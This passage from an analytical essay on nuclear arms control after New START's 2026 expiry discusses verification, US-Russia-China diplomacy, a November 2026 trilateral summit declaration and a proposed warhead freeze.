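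Treaties also provide information and build trust. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026) explained why numerical limits mean little without inspections and agreed definitions. To comply with New START, the United States had disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its submarines, and Lewis believed the Navy could restore them fairly easily. The Navy could also put more warheads on the missiles in the remaining tubes, and without inspections Russia would not know about either change.

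Definitions cause similar trouble. Lewis complained that Russia treats its Oreshnik missile as intercontinental or intermediate-range, whichever suits it. New START's detailed rules limited this kind of evasion. A treaty that fixed arsenals at their present size would restore many of these benefits, so the value of verification is a better argument for agreements in general than for deep cuts.

### The politics of 2026

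New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep observing its main limits for another year, without inspections. Lewis and Stein described a reported "handshake" agreement to stay within the limits for six months while the two sides discussed a new treaty. But the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) records that President Trump turned down Putin's offer. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a new era of arms control that would include China. In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington was refusing talks under current conditions.

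China has long refused to negotiate limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. Its officials argue that China, with about 620 warheads, is in a different position from countries with more than 5,000 each, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). China and the United States last held formal talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023. China then declined to continue them, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan.

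The NPT's members held their review conference in spring 2026, less than three months after New START expired, but it did not bring the largest powers into negotiations. In December, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association wrote that there were still no negotiations with Russia or China in any format, and that the major nuclear powers had made no progress on disarmament for more than 15 years.

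Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. Their joint declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), has four points, and only the last is about nuclear weapons. It repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. It sets no limits on arsenals and no date for talks. Putin said it set no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

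Kimball called the result useful but far from sufficient. The three countries, with Britain and France, had already made the same statement about nuclear war in 2022, when they also said they wanted to work towards a world without nuclear weapons. The five have held regular talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without agreeing on any limits.

The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks on nuclear arms control, either with the United States alone or with China as well. Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) adds that Ryabkov thought the meeting might bring detailed discussions closer. He also said it would be rash to treat security as a matter of nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapons were appearing.

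The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports one hint of a possible bargain. It quotes Trump as saying on the morning of the summit that China had offered to stop its build-up if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. Trump said that a country needs only "about ten", but that such a cut would be hard to make. Xi's published statement left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia cut first. This may signal flexibility, though Xi did not explain the omission.

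The United States could give up 2,000 warheads with little change to its deployed force, because about 1,930 of the 3,700 in its stockpile are not deployed. Such a cut might make little difference to the size of a war. It could matter more if China, in return, stayed at 620 warheads instead of growing to 1,500. On the invented flattening curve, if every warhead exploded, the American cut would spare about 13 million people and the Chinese limit about 96 million. An American government that believed the threshold argument would therefore have a strong reason to accept the trade.

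Kimball proposes a freeze as a first step. The five nuclear-armed members of the NPT would stop increasing their forces, especially long-range missiles and bombers, and would promise not to add warheads to the missiles and aircraft they already have. Meanwhile, Russia and the United States would negotiate a successor to New START. A freeze would need less trust than a deep cut, because a government that discovered cheating would still have all its weapons. But it would restrain China most, since China's arsenal is growing fastest, so China might refuse unless Russia and the United States offered cuts in return.
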